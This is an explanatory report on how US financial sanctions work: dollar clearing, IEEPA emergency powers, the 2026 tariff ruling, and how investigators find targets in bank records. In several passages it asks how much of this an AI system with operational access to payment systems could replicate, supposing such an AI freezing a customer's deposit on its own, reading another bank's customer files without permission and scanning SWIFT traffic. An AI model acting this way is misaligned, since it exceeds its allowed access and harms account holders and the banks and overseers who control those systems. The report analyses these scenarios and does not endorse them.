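# The US sanctions apparatus, and how much of it an AI with access to payment systems could replicate

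## How dollar payments pass through the United States

Economic sanctions are restrictions that a government puts on trade and finance with a foreign country, company or person, to punish the target or press it to change its behavior. The strongest American sanctions work through banks. A company on the US Treasury's blacklist usually can no longer pay or receive dollars, even for trade that never enters the United States. The US government has relied heavily on this tool in recent years. New designations, or additions to the list, rose from 743 in 2021 to more than 2,200 in 2022, the year Russia invaded Ukraine, and passed 2,300 in 2023, according to Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Subduing the Enemy Without Fighting*.

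*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman 2019) traces this kind of power to two conditions: jurisdiction over a network's central points, and domestic institutions able to use it. An AI system that could operate payment systems without a government behind it would have neither in the ordinary sense. How much of the American power it could still replicate depends on how much of that power comes from the payment infrastructure and how much from the law.

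### One payment from Istanbul to Jakarta

Suppose a Turkish importer buys $5 million of palm oil from an Indonesian producer under a contract priced in dollars. The importer banks in Istanbul and the producer in Jakarta. Neither bank has an account at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Instead, each has a correspondent account (an account that one bank keeps at another) at a large bank in New York. The Istanbul bank's correspondent is Bank A, and the Jakarta bank's is Bank B.

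1. The importer tells the Istanbul bank to pay, and the bank takes $5 million off the importer's dollar balance. No money has left Turkey yet.
2. The Istanbul bank sends Bank A an instruction over SWIFT, the international bank messaging network: debit our account and pay Bank B, for the Jakarta bank, for the producer.
3. Bank A checks that the account can cover the payment, compares the names in the message with the sanctions list, and debits the account.
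4. Bank A pays Bank B through one of two American systems, CHIPS or Fedwire.
5. Bank B runs its own checks, credits the Jakarta bank's account and sends word to Jakarta over SWIFT.
6. The Jakarta bank credits the producer.

At the end the $5 million is still in New York. It has moved from one foreign bank's account to another's.

Real payments vary from this pattern, but each version below still changes a ledger in the United States. If both foreign banks use the same New York correspondent, step 4 disappears because that bank debits one account and credits the other on its own books. A small bank with no New York account goes through a bigger bank in its region, which adds another bank to the chain. Banks can also split the instruction in two, sending the customer's details straight from Istanbul to Jakarta and a separate bank-to-bank order to New York to move the funds.

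### Messaging, clearing and settlement

Messaging carries the payment instruction, clearing then works out who owes what to whom, and settlement transfers the money owed. Different organizations handle these steps under different laws, but people often confuse them, especially when they describe a country as "cut off from SWIFT".

SWIFT (the company now writes it Swift) carries messages between financial institutions but does not transfer funds, as a primer from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, stresses. It is a cooperative of financial institutions, headquartered near Brussels. European and American banks founded it in 1973, Farrell and Newman recount, partly because they feared dependence on a rival system belonging to the bank that became Citibank, and they chose Belgium to stay out of the rivalry between New York and London. More than 11,500 institutions in over 200 countries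 and territories now belong, according to the company's entry at the Singapore FinTech Festival. Traffic, which includes securities and other business as well as payments, averaged 53.3 million messages a day in 2024, according to the chief executive's letter to shareholders, cited in Payment Expert's *Does Swift still have the network effect that counts?* (2025). Swift's *A year of shared progress* (2025) gives a one-day record of over 68 million. It also reports that the old message format for cross-border payments ended on 22 November 2025. The replacement, ISO 20022, holds richer and more structured data, which makes messages easier for computers to read and search.

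CHIPS, the Clearing House Interbank Payments System, clears and settles payments. Its operator, The Clearing House, is a private company that Payments Dive describes as bank-owned. CHIPS reduces the funding its members need by offsetting their payments. If Bank A owes Bank B $5 million for the palm oil, and Bank B owes Bank A $4.8 million for other customers' business, CHIPS can release both payments in full while only $200,000 of funding changes hands. An algorithm looks for such matches across all members throughout the day. According to The Clearing House's *CHIPS® Delivers Record Value and Resilience for Participants in 2025* (2026), the system can settle $2 trillion of payments with about $96 billion of funding, compared with an estimated $442 billion if each payment had to settle individually. Members supply that funding from their accounts at the Federal Reserve, so CHIPS also depends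 on the central bank's ledger.

The Clearing House's *CHIPS® Network Volume and Value Statistics* (2026) reports that CHIPS handled an average of 632,419 payments a day in 2025, worth $2.01 trillion, among only 42 participants. In the first 83 business days of 2026, the daily average was $2.21 trillion.

Fedwire is the public system, run by the twelve regional Reserve Banks. It settles each payment individually, without offsetting it against others. According to the official description of the *Fedwire Funds Services Data*, a participant instructs a Reserve Bank to debit its account and credit another participant's, and only institutions with an account at a Reserve Bank can take part.

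Fedwire had about 7,300 participants in 2008, according to the *Fedwire Funds Services Data* page. Settlement is immediate, final and irrevocable, in money that is a direct claim on the central bank (Federal Reserve, 2025). A single transfer can be as large as one cent under $10 billion, but the median in 2024 was about $18,000. Fedwire carried an average of $4.5 trillion a day that year, according to the Federal Reserve's *Payment System and Reserve Bank Oversight*, and by July 2025 Federal Reserve Financial Services, the Reserve Banks' payments arm, put the daily average above $4.7 trillion. The Fedwire and CHIPS totals both include payments between American firms, so neither measures foreign use of the dollar.

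### Why two foreigners need an American bank

A dollar in a bank account is a debt the bank owes its customer. The palm oil producer has a claim on the Jakarta bank, which has a claim on Bank B, which has a claim on the Federal Reserve. Moving dollars from one bank to another requires changing the entries on a ledger that both banks share, directly or through their correspondents. The most widely shared dollar ledgers are those of the big New York banks and, above them, the Federal Reserve.

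Some dollar payments can be settled outside the United States. If the importer and the producer both had accounts at the same Istanbul bank, it could settle the payment on its own books. Hong Kong has had a local dollar clearing system since 2000, which settles payments across accounts at HSBC. Offshore settlement reduces contact with American banks but doesn't end the dependence on them, because a bank that pays out more dollars offshore than it takes in must eventually cover the difference, usually through New York.

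US jurisdiction applies at steps 3 to 5 of the payment. Sanctions rules bind "US persons", which include American citizens and residents, companies organized under American law (with their foreign branches) and anyone physically in the United States. Bank A and Bank B both qualify, as would the New York branch of a French or Japanese bank. An order can stop the payment even if the importer, the producer and their two banks are all foreign, because it binds the banks in the middle. While the $5 million is in an account at Bank A, it is also property under US jurisdiction, and the bank can freeze it. A foreign bank that knowingly sends a forbidden payment through New York can itself be penalized, because American law also prohibits causing someone else to commit a violation.

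SWIFT is harder for Washington to control because it is subject primarily to Belgian and EU law. It disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 under an EU measure adopted after American pressure.

### What a hub gives a government

Farrell and Newman argue that banks, like websites, tend to connect to whoever already has the most connections, because that lets them reach the most users. A few hubs end up with most of the links, and a bank that leaves a hub is worse off unless everyone else leaves too. This can happen without anyone planning it, as with SWIFT, which banks built because they wanted a cheaper alternative to telex.

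A government that controls such a hub can learn what others are doing from the traffic that passes through it (the *panopticon effect*) and can deny others the use of the network (the *chokepoint effect*). Earlier scholars tended to measure economic power by the size of a country's market or by how much one country needed another's goods. Neither measure explains how the United States can obstruct a sale of palm oil from Indonesia to Turkey when it is neither buyer nor seller.

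Jurisdiction over a hub is not enough to cut other countries off from it, however, as Farrell and Newman argue by comparing SWIFT with the internet. Much of the world's web traffic runs through American companies and data centers, so Washington had jurisdiction there. It used that position to gather intelligence (the panopticon effect), but it had few legal tools for ordering technology companies to shut other countries out (the chokepoint effect), and it had committed itself to an open internet. In finance it had the legal tools for both, though for SWIFT it also needed Europe's cooperation. The EU also had jurisdiction over SWIFT, but its decision-making was so fragmented that it probably would not have acted against Iran without American pressure.

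Two cases cannot prove a general theory, and Farrell and Newman themselves call the exercise a plausibility probe. They also mention dollar clearing only in passing, as an area where anecdotal evidence points the same way. The theory seems to fit dollar clearing at least as well as it fits SWIFT, though, since CHIPS and Fedwire are both on American soil and no second government shares control of them. The Clearing House's figures are consistent with the predicted concentration, too. Between 2011 and 2025 the number of CHIPS participants fell from 52 to 42 while the value they handled each day rose by a quarter. (Bank mergers may account for some of that.)

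Farrell and Newman attribute to Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye an older view that global networks have several hubs and that lopsided dependence should fade as the gaps between those hubs fill in. Some recent evidence supports this view. The Georgetown Security Studies Review reports that between 90 and 99 percent of trade between Russia and China now settles in rubles and yuan. Transactions on China's cross-border yuan system, CIPS, tripled between 2020 and 2024. Yet the dollar is still on one side of 89 percent of foreign exchange trades, and the yuan's share of global payments is 2.88 percent. So far, the countries with most to fear from sanctions have built alternative payment channels, while most other payment traffic has stayed in the dollar system.

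### Who gives the orders

The second condition, suitable institutions, matters here because the hub of the dollar system consists of private banks that earn fees by making payments, rather than a single switch. Without a legal requirement, Bank A would have no reason to turn away the palm oil money, and if it did, the Istanbul bank could use a competitor. A cutoff works only if every American bank refuses the same customer at about the same time, and keeps refusing. The law coordinates these refusals through a public list, a duty to obey it and penalties for banks that do not.

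The President declares the national emergency on which most sanctions programs rest, usually under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), part of the Treasury, maintains the sanctions list, licenses exceptions and fines violators. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), also part of the Treasury, collects banks' reports of suspicious activity and can restrict a foreign bank's accounts in the United States. The State Department provides foreign policy guidance and chooses some of the targets. The Justice Department prosecutes willful violations. The Federal Reserve regulates certain banks, and provides and oversees payment systems (Congressional Research Service, *Federal Reserve*, 2025). State bank regulators, especially New York's, license many foreign banks' branches and can fine those banks or threaten to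 revoke the licenses.

Most of these bodies never handle payments. OFAC has *legal authority*, the power to issue orders that courts uphold and that others must obey, but its officials cannot themselves stop the $5 million on its way from Bank A to Bank B. They publish a name and rely on the banks to act. A payments clerk at Bank A has *operational access*, the practical ability to read, hold, send or reroute payments, or to change the rules a payment system runs on, without legal authority to command anyone. The clerk could hold the palm oil payment this afternoon, but could not oblige Bank B, or any other bank, to do the same tomorrow.

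Software already does much of the clerk's work, and an AI system could hold the same kind of access at one bank or at many. Farrell and Newman allow that either physical access to a hub or jurisdiction over it can be enough to collect the information that passes through, which leaves some room for such an actor in their account. Denying others the use of the network and penalizing those who help them seem to require more than physical access. The American apparatus finds targets, lists them, stops their payments, grants exceptions, cuts off foreign banks and punishes violations. Which of those functions could an AI replicate with operational access alone?

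## Declaring an emergency under IEEPA

A bank's duty to refuse a payment usually starts with a decision by the President. Congress first delegated this kind of power in the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, which let Woodrow Wilson control trade and finance with the enemy during the First World War. According to *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (Casey, Rennack and Elsea, 2024), Congress extended the 1917 act to peacetime emergencies in the 1930s, and from 1945 to the early 1970s it was the main legal basis for Cold War sanctions. Presidents also used it for purposes that had little to do with enemies, such as discouraging people from hoarding gold.

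A Senate committee formed in 1973 found four outdated emergencies still in force, as Becky Little recounts for History.com. The oldest was Franklin Roosevelt's bank emergency of 1933. Congress responded in 1976 with the National Emergencies Act, which sets the procedure for declaring and ending any national emergency, and in 1977 with IEEPA. IEEPA took over the peacetime economic powers of the 1917 act, which became a wartime law again.

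### The procedure

The text of the U.S. Code's *International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, together with the 1976 act and the usual form of executive orders, produces this sequence:

1. The President finds an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to American national security, foreign policy or the economy. The threat must come wholly or largely from abroad, but IEEPA does not define the phrase any further.
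2. The President declares a national emergency over that threat, sends the proclamation to Congress and publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The proclamation has legal effect only if it specifies which laws the President intends to use, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026). A new threat needs a new declaration.
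3. An executive order, usually the same document, sets out what is forbidden and the criteria for choosing targets. An order of 1995, for example, covered people who threatened to disrupt the Middle East peace process.
4. The order passes the President's powers to the Secretary of the Treasury, who normally has to consult the State Department about targets. The Treasury leaves the daily work to OFAC.
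5. OFAC writes regulations that define the order's terms and tell banks what to do with the property it covers.
6. The President reports to Congress immediately on the threat, the powers used and the countries concerned, and then at least every six months. IEEPA also requires the President to consult Congress beforehand "in every possible instance".
7. The emergency lapses after a year unless the President publishes a notice continuing it and sends the notice to Congress.

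A President can complete the first three steps in a single day with one signature. No court or member of Congress has to approve.

The seventh step has become routine. Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran on 14 November 1979, ten days after Iranian students seized the US embassy in Tehran, and it is still in force. Donald Trump extended it for another year in the White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2026), dated 3 November. The notice's two reasons are that relations with Iran are not yet normal and that the January 1981 agreements that ended the hostage crisis are not yet fully in effect. A separate Iran emergency dates from 1995.

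The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* puts the number of national emergencies in force at about 48. Most of them probably rely on IEEPA. Casey and colleagues counted 69 IEEPA emergencies declared by 15 January 2024, of which 39 were still in force. The exact total is uncertain because the status of some emergencies is unclear. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) includes an Iran declaration from April 1980 that no President appears to have ended or renewed. According to the center, the 1995 Iran emergency also technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal notice was late.

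### What the President may order

One provision of IEEPA lets the President investigate, regulate or prohibit transfers of credit or payments through any bank if a foreign country or foreign national has some interest in them. A second provision covers foreign interests in property of every kind and grants a longer list of powers. Both apply only to people or property under US jurisdiction.

| Verb | What it permits | Example |
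|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Demanding records and sworn reports about a transaction before, during or after it | The Treasury requires Bank A to hand over its records of the Istanbul bank's payments |
| Block during the pendency of an investigation | Freezing property while officials are still gathering evidence | Bank A holds the importer's $5 million before the Treasury has decided whether to list the importer |
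| Regulate | Setting conditions on a transaction | Bank A may process payments for palm oil but not for machinery |
| Direct and compel | Ordering someone to act | In 1981 American banks had to move frozen Iranian deposits to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York |
| Nullify, void | Canceling legal rights in property | In 1981 Carter canceled court orders that American creditors had won against frozen Iranian assets |
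| Prevent, prohibit | Forbidding a transaction in advance | Bank A may not make any payment for a listed importer |

The Supreme Court upheld both 1981 measures that year in *Dames & Moore v. Regan*. In 2001, after the September 11 attacks, Congress added the power to block property during an investigation. The ordinary freeze on a listed company does not depend on that power, because an order prohibiting every transfer and withdrawal has the same effect.

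IEEPA also bars the President from restricting some dealings. The main exemption covers information in any format, including books, films, photographs and news feeds, whether entering or leaving the country. An American bookshop can therefore import an Iranian novel even when almost all other trade with Iran is illegal. The law also exempts ordinary travel expenses and personal communications that carry nothing of value.

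The exemption for humanitarian donations is weaker. It covers donated goods meant to relieve suffering, such as food, clothing and medicine, but not commercial sales. The President can also override it by determining that the donations would seriously impair the response to the emergency, result from coercion of the donor or recipient, or would endanger American forces in or near combat. Presidents commonly make the first of these determinations in the executive order itself.

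A freeze leaves ownership with the target. Only one clause, also from 2001, lets the President take foreign property outright. It applies only when the United States is engaged in armed hostilities, or a foreign country or foreign nationals have attacked it, and the President must also determine that the owner planned, authorized, aided or took part in the hostilities or attack. George W. Bush used this power to take Iraqi state property in 2003, in an order recorded in the notes to *50 USC 1702*.

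The war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026 seems to meet the first condition. An American military blockade was still in place at the end of November, according to PBS News' *Iranians feel the pain of the U.S. military blockade* (2026). Once American forces are fighting a country, IEEPA makes it US policy to seek the seizure of that country's foreign financial assets "as appropriate". It is unclear whether Trump has used the confiscation clause. The Brennan Center's list, current to 24 June, shows no new order under the 1979 or 1995 Iran emergency after the fighting started, and the November renewal notice does not mention confiscation. But the list's entry on Iraq omits Bush's 2003 confiscation, so the list could also have missed one against Iran.

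### Protection for banks that obey

A freeze stops a bank from paying out money that still belongs to the customer and that the bank has promised to repay. Section 1702(a)(3) of IEEPA protects the bank by treating obedience to an order as a "full acquittance and discharge" of its obligation, to the extent that it obeyed. The section also bars courts from holding anyone liable for something they did, or failed to do, in good faith under the act.

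Suppose the Turkish palm oil importer also keeps $2 million on deposit at Bank A in New York. OFAC lists the importer on Monday. On Tuesday the importer asks for its money, Bank A refuses, and the importer sues in New York for breach of contract.

1. The importer proves that it had a deposit, that it asked for the money and that the bank refused. Normally that would win the case.
2. Bank A shows the court the executive order and OFAC's regulations, which forbid it to transfer a listed company's property.
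3. Bank A then invokes section 1702(a)(3). It refused in good faith because of the order, so the court cannot make it pay damages.
4. The court dismisses the claim. The $2 million stays at Bank A in a blocked account in the importer's name, until OFAC licenses a payment or lifts the freeze.

Bank A still owes the $2 million. The discharge applies only "to the extent" of the bank's compliance, which here seems to cover the delay but not the debt itself. If the Treasury ordered Bank A to pay the deposit to someone else, as happened with Iranian deposits in 1981, the bank would not have to pay the importer as well. In either case, the importer's dispute is with OFAC, and suing the bank will not resolve it.

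The good-faith wording probably also protects a bank that makes an honest mistake and freezes the wrong customer's account because of a shared name. The wording does not bind foreign courts. In 1987 an English court ordered Bankers Trust, a New York bank, to pay a Libyan state bank dollars held at its London branch, even though the United States had frozen Libyan assets the year before.

Now suppose OFAC has issued no order, and an AI system with access to Bank A's software has frozen the $2 million on its own. If the importer proves the same facts, Bank A has no defense under IEEPA, and a court would very likely order the bank to pay, perhaps with interest. The freeze might last hours or days, until someone noticed, but the bank would then have strong reason to release the money.

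### *Learning Resources v. Trump*

In 2025 Trump became the first President to use IEEPA to impose tariffs. He declared emergencies over drug trafficking and the trade deficit, and imposed duties of at least 10 percent on imports from all trading partners. At one point the total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145 percent. Several small businesses and 12 states sued. On 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs.

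The government relied on two words in IEEPA's list of powers, "regulate" and "importation". Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, started from the Constitution, which gives Congress the power to tax. A tariff is a tax on imports. Hundreds of federal laws let officials regulate something, but the government could not identify one in which the power to regulate included the power to tax. The Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, regulates securities trading but cannot tax it. Roberts also pointed out that IEEPA covers exports as well as imports. Since the Constitution forbids taxes on exports, the government's reading would make part of the act unconstitutional.

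Justice Elena Kagan made a similar argument by counting nine verbs and eleven kinds of dealing with property in IEEPA, which combine into 99 possible actions. None of the other 98 raises revenue, so it would be odd for the remaining one to include a power to tax.

The six justices in the majority disagreed about whether to rely on the "major questions doctrine", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026). Under that doctrine, the executive needs clear permission from Congress before it claims a power of vast economic and political importance. Roberts, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett relied on it as well as the text, while Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought an ordinary reading of the text was enough. Because only three justices joined the part of Roberts's opinion about the doctrine, that part does not bind lower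 courts.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh, joined by Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, dissented. He argued that tariffs have always been a normal way to regulate imports. Richard Nixon imposed a 10 percent tariff in 1971, and in 1975 an appeals court upheld it under wording in the Trading with the Enemy Act that Congress put into IEEPA two years later. Kavanaugh also thought the majority's result made little practical sense, since it let a President ban all imports from China but not charge a $1 tariff on them. Thomas added in a separate dissent that Congress may freely delegate the power to impose import duties, because the founders regarded importing as a privilege, not a right.

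The Nixon precedent seems to be the dissent's best argument, because it involved the same words and Congress had good reason to know about it. Roberts replied that one limited decision by a specialized lower court had not settled what the words meant. He answered the point about the $1 tariff by saying that a tariff is not a milder kind of ban, because it raises money for the Treasury from American importers, which nothing else on the list does.

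The ruling leaves the power to freeze property intact. The majority described IEEPA's verbs as tools for sanctioning foreigners and controlling the Americans who deal with them, and cited past bans on transactions as examples. Jackson quoted a 1977 Senate report that described the aim as "to control or freeze property transactions where a foreign interest is involved". The dissenters would have given the President even more power than the majority did. On the day of the ruling, Trump issued an order that ended certain tariffs and modified a two-week-old Iran order. The 1995 Iran emergency remained in effect, and he renewed it on 2 March.

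The Court left open how far "regulate" extends. Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett also rejected an exemption for emergency laws from the major questions doctrine, so a President who used IEEPA for some other new purpose might have trouble in court. An ordinary freeze is much safer because the statute explicitly authorizes it and presidents have used it for decades.

### Can Congress end an emergency?

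The 1976 act originally let Congress end an emergency by a vote of both chambers, without the President's agreement. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not cancel executive actions in this way. Congress then changed the act to require a joint resolution, which the President can veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so a President with the support of slightly more than a third of either chamber can keep an emergency in force.

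Critics argue that this leaves Congress with little control. Casey and colleagues report that Congress did not attempt to end an IEEPA emergency until 2023, and that some experts consider the annual renewals a formality. The number of ongoing IEEPA emergencies has climbed steadily since the mid-1980s, according to a post from the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank. Presidents declared about seven national emergencies of all kinds per four-year term between 1981 and the start of 2025, according to a New York Times analysis carried by The Spokesman-Review. Trump declared that many in the first month of his second term.

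In *Learning Resources*, Roberts wrote that, on the government's view, only a veto-proof majority in Congress could restrain the President. Kavanaugh replied that Congress has other ways to restrain him. Either chamber can refuse to fund a program, and members can hold up nominations or other bills until the President gives way.

Kavanaugh was writing about tariffs, and his argument seems weaker for financial sanctions. The government needs money and customs officers to collect a tariff, whereas private banks carry out a freeze, largely at their own expense. If Congress cut OFAC's budget, new listings and licenses would slow down, but banks would still have to obey the existing prohibitions.

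The case for a fast executive power is that money moves quickly. In November 1979 Carter acted amid reports that Iran was about to withdraw its deposits from American banks. If Congress had debated the freeze first, Iran might have withdrawn most of the money. Casey and colleagues note that Congress has repeatedly directed presidents to use IEEPA, and some scholars regard the act as a way to carry out Congress's wishes quickly. A long emergency therefore doesn't always mean that Congress has lost control, since many members may approve of the sanctions.

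Still, the need for speed justifies the first freeze much better than it justifies a forty-seventh renewal. One option Casey and colleagues discuss is to require Congress to approve emergencies by joint resolution. If approval came after the declaration, the President could still freeze assets on the first day, but sanctions would need continuing support to survive. However, a deadlocked Congress could accidentally end a sanctions program and release assets the government was holding as leverage. IEEPA would only partly reduce this risk, by letting the President keep property frozen after an emergency ends if claims against the country require it.

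## Finding the target in payment records

An executive order sets the criteria for a freeze, but officials must show that a particular company or person meets them. Much of their evidence comes from the banks that will later have to stop that target's payments.

### What banks report

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 requires banks and many other businesses that handle money to keep records and report to the Treasury. A bank files a *suspicious activity report* (SAR) when it suspects that a transaction, usually of $5,000 or more, involves crime or has no apparent lawful purpose. The report describes what the bank noticed. The bank must generally file it within 30 days and must not tell the customer. A bank also files a currency transaction report, whether or not it suspects anything, when someone deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day.

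FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 4.8 million SARs and 21.5 million currency reports in the year to September 2025. Other filings, such as Americans' declarations of their foreign accounts, bring the total above 28 million. Staff at 464 federal, state and local agencies can search the reports with FinCEN's own tool, and some federal agencies have a more direct connection. Together they ran nearly 64 million searches that year.

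Suspicious activity reports (SARs) are probably more useful for sanctions than currency reports, because a front company abroad has little reason to carry cash into an American bank branch. FinCEN used SARs to trace about $9 billion of suspected Iranian "shadow banking" in 2024, according to Compliance Week's *FinCEN flags $9 billion in Iranian shadow-banking activity*. Shadow-banking networks use companies outside Iran to pay and collect money for Iranians who cannot use foreign banks openly. FinCEN also relied on payment analysis for its finding against Banque Misr UAE.

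A single SAR rarely proves much. Suppose Bank A sees the Turkish palm oil importer pay a shipping company in Dubai, and Bank B sees the same shipping company collect money from thirty other new firms. Neither bank knows what the other saw, but if both file SARs, FinCEN can compare them. Banks can also compare some information directly. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act protects them from liability when they share information about possible money laundering or terrorism, and more than 7,200 institutions have registered to do so. In June 2026 FinCEN confirmed that the protection also covers suspected fraud, according to Gibson Dunn's *Mid-Year Developments in Anti-Money Laundering in 2026* (2026).

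### What officials can demand

A report contains only what the bank noticed and chose to write down. To get the underlying records, OFAC can issue an administrative subpoena, which needs no judge's approval. The regulation, quoted in *Treasury's Terrorist Finance Program's Access to Information* (Elsea and Murphy, 2006), covers "all books, papers, and documents" related to a matter under investigation. Customers have little protection. The Supreme Court held in 1976 that the Constitution does not shield records a customer has turned over to a bank. A privacy law generally requires the government to notify the customer, but it covers only individuals and small partnerships, so a trading company would get no notice.

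To use a subpoena, officials need to know which bank to ask. If they don't know, Section 314(a) lets law enforcement agencies ask thousands of institutions at once, through FinCEN, whether they have dealt with a suspect. The agency needs credible evidence of terrorism or money laundering. In fiscal 2025, agencies made 1,065 requests about 6,883 subjects. Nearly 14,000 institutions took part and reported 64,259 matches, or about nine per subject. A match shows only that an account or transaction exists, so investigators then need a subpoena to see the details.

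Since 2021 the Treasury and the Justice Department have also been able to subpoena records from any foreign bank with a correspondent account in the United States, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN)* (2026) explains. The subpoena requires a criminal, money laundering or forfeiture investigation, but it can cover records held abroad, including those of customers who have never sent a dollar through New York. If the bank refuses, the government can order its American correspondents to close its accounts. Here the chokepoint effect strengthens the panopticon effect, because the threat of losing access to dollars persuades foreign banks to hand over records.

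A bank that obeys a US subpoena may break its own country's privacy law. A legal note, *Tracking Terrorist Financing Through SWIFT* (2007), argues that the tests American courts apply to such conflicts are largely unworkable, and that Washington should rely on agreements with foreign governments instead. The United States later took this approach with SWIFT.

### The Terrorist Finance Tracking Program

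Shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Treasury began to subpoena SWIFT's records, using IEEPA and the terrorism emergency that George W. Bush declared that month. SWIFT is Belgian, but it had an American office. Until the end of 2009, it kept all relevant messages on two identical servers, one in Europe and one in the United States, according to the European Commission's *Joint Review Report of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022). The Treasury could therefore obtain the record of even a euro payment between two European banks.

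The CIA ran the program under Treasury oversight, according to Finextra's *US government taps Swift data*. It stayed secret until several newspapers reported it on the night of 22 June 2006, according to CJR's *Press Sheds Light on Another Secret Program* (2006). Treasury Secretary John Snow then confirmed and defended it. A week later the House passed a resolution supporting the program and condemning the leak. Europeans were more worried about privacy. Belgium's data protection commission found that SWIFT had broken Belgian law, but cleared the company in December 2008, according to Swift's *Terrorist Finance Tracking Program*.

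From January 2010, SWIFT stored many of its messages only in Europe. The Treasury kept the same subpoena power, but much of the data was no longer in the United States. *The New Network Literature* (Stuster 2021) reviews a book in which Harold James argues that when a dominant country frequently uses its position in a network, it prompts others to build alternatives. SWIFT's move looks like a mild example, though the company also wanted more capacity.

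The United States and the EU signed an interim agreement in November 2009, which the European Parliament rejected in February 2010. A revised version took effect that August. Its text is in CVCE's *Agreement on the processing and transfer of financial messaging data* (2013). The process works like this:

1. The Treasury draws up a request, normally once a month, for particular types of message from particular regions. OFAC's director gives final approval.
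2. Europol, the EU's police agency, checks that the request is necessary and as narrow as possible. Its confirmation makes the request binding in the EU.
3. SWIFT sends the data to the Treasury.
4. Before each search, an analyst records the evidence that links the subject to terrorism.
5. Overseers appointed by SWIFT and the European Commission review every search and can block it.
6. The Treasury deletes any data that no search has extracted within five years of receiving it.

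The agreement excludes data on the Single Euro Payments Area, the EU's system for ordinary euro transfers. It renews every year unless one side gives six months' notice.

The program is less useful for sanctions than its size suggests, because the agreement allows searches only for terrorism and its financing. OFAC cannot use it to look for a Russian oligarch's companies or a trader who is merely evading oil sanctions, though some Iranian cases might qualify if the money goes to armed groups. The agreement also bans data mining and automated profiling, so the Treasury has to start with a suspect. An AI system that could read SWIFT's traffic could instead look for suspicious patterns across all the payments it saw.

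From December 2018 to November 2021, analysts ran 29,807 searches and the overseers blocked 114 of them as too broad. EU reviewers found no violations in a sample of 20. This is some evidence that analysts follow the rules, but it doesn't show whether the Treasury collects more than it needs, because the Treasury will not publish detailed figures on how much data it receives. After allegations that American authorities had also accessed SWIFT's servers without authorization, the European Parliament called for the agreement to be suspended, though it could not suspend it itself, as Out-Law reported. The agreement was still operating in February 2026, when the European Commission set out plans for an EU system by 2030 that would also cover ordinary euro transfers and crypto.

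### Evidence from outside the banks

Bitcoin and many other cryptocurrencies record every transfer on a public ledger, so anyone can follow money from one address to the next without a subpoena. Analysts group addresses that seem to have the same owner, for example because a single transaction spent money from all of them. The ledger doesn't contain names, so investigators often identify the owner only when the money reaches an exchange that has checked its customers' identities, and they usually need legal power to get the exchange's records. FinCEN estimates that Iranian crypto activity has reached billions of dollars a year, according to Gibson Dunn.

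Intelligence agencies contribute intercepted communications and informants' reports, which may reveal the purpose of a payment as well as its route. Allied governments also share information. FinCEN belongs to the Egmont Group, a network of 182 national financial intelligence units. In fiscal 2025 it sent other members 539 requests and received 888 unsolicited tips.

The Treasury can also pay insiders for information. Under a rule FinCEN proposed in April 2026, a whistleblower whose information leads to penalties of more than $1 million, including for breaches of IEEPA, could receive up to 30 percent of the money collected. FinCEN opened an online portal for tips in February 2026, according to the National Law Review's *Narco Traffickers in the Classroom—and Whistleblowers at the Gate* (2026). FinCEN evaluated 198 new tips and referrals in fiscal 2025, but will not take applications for awards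 until the rule is final. The program is mainly meant to punish violators, but an employee who reports an evasion scheme may also name the person behind it.

### Who owns the importer?

Suppose an Iranian businessman on the sanctions list secretly controls the Turkish palm oil importer. The message that reaches Bank A contains the importer's name, address and account number, the amount, and perhaps an invoice number, but nothing about the businessman.

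Someone operating Bank A's payment system could learn more from older messages. They might find that the importer started trading eight months ago, has already sent $60 million, and spends more on tankers than on palm oil. A company with this record could be a front or a fast-growing commodity trader.

The Justice Department now opens a criminal investigation and subpoenas the Istanbul bank. The account file names a 24-year-old Turkish citizen as the importer's only shareholder. Two documents in the file connect the importer to the businessman: a power of attorney lets his brother run the account, and a loan agreement shows that the businessman supplied the company's capital.

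| Record | Operator of Bank A's payment system | US government |
|---|---|---|
| Importer's name, address and account number | Reads them in the message | Subpoenas Bank A |
| Importer's payments through other New York banks | Sees them only if those banks share them | Subpoenas each bank |
| Power of attorney and loan agreement | Can ask the Istanbul bank, which may refuse | Subpoenas the Istanbul bank or asks Turkish authorities |
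| Messages between the importer and the businessman | Has no access | Uses a warrant, intelligence or an informant |

Bank A has some leverage of its own, since it can close the Istanbul bank's account if that bank won't answer its questions. An AI with access to the Istanbul bank's customer files could read the power of attorney without asking anyone. But the AI could see only the systems it had entered, whereas the government can follow a trail to a bank or company it had not heard of the day before.

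Some of the evidence that identifies a sanctioned person isn't in bank records. Between 2018 and 2022, IMG Academy, a Florida boarding school, enrolled two children whose parents were on the sanctions list for supporting a Mexican drug trafficking organization. The National Law Review reports that other people in Mexico, who were not on the list, often paid the tuition. The parents' names were in the school's enrollment agreements.

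### How the evidence goes wrong

Banks have good reason to over-report suspicious activity. FinCEN can fine a bank for failing to report it, and its penalties in fiscal 2025 exceeded $1.3 billion, nearly all of it from TD Bank. A bank that reports an innocent customer usually faces no penalty, and the law protects it from lawsuits over the report. Critics call the result *defensive filing*, because banks send in weak reports to protect themselves. Investigators then have to sort through these reports.

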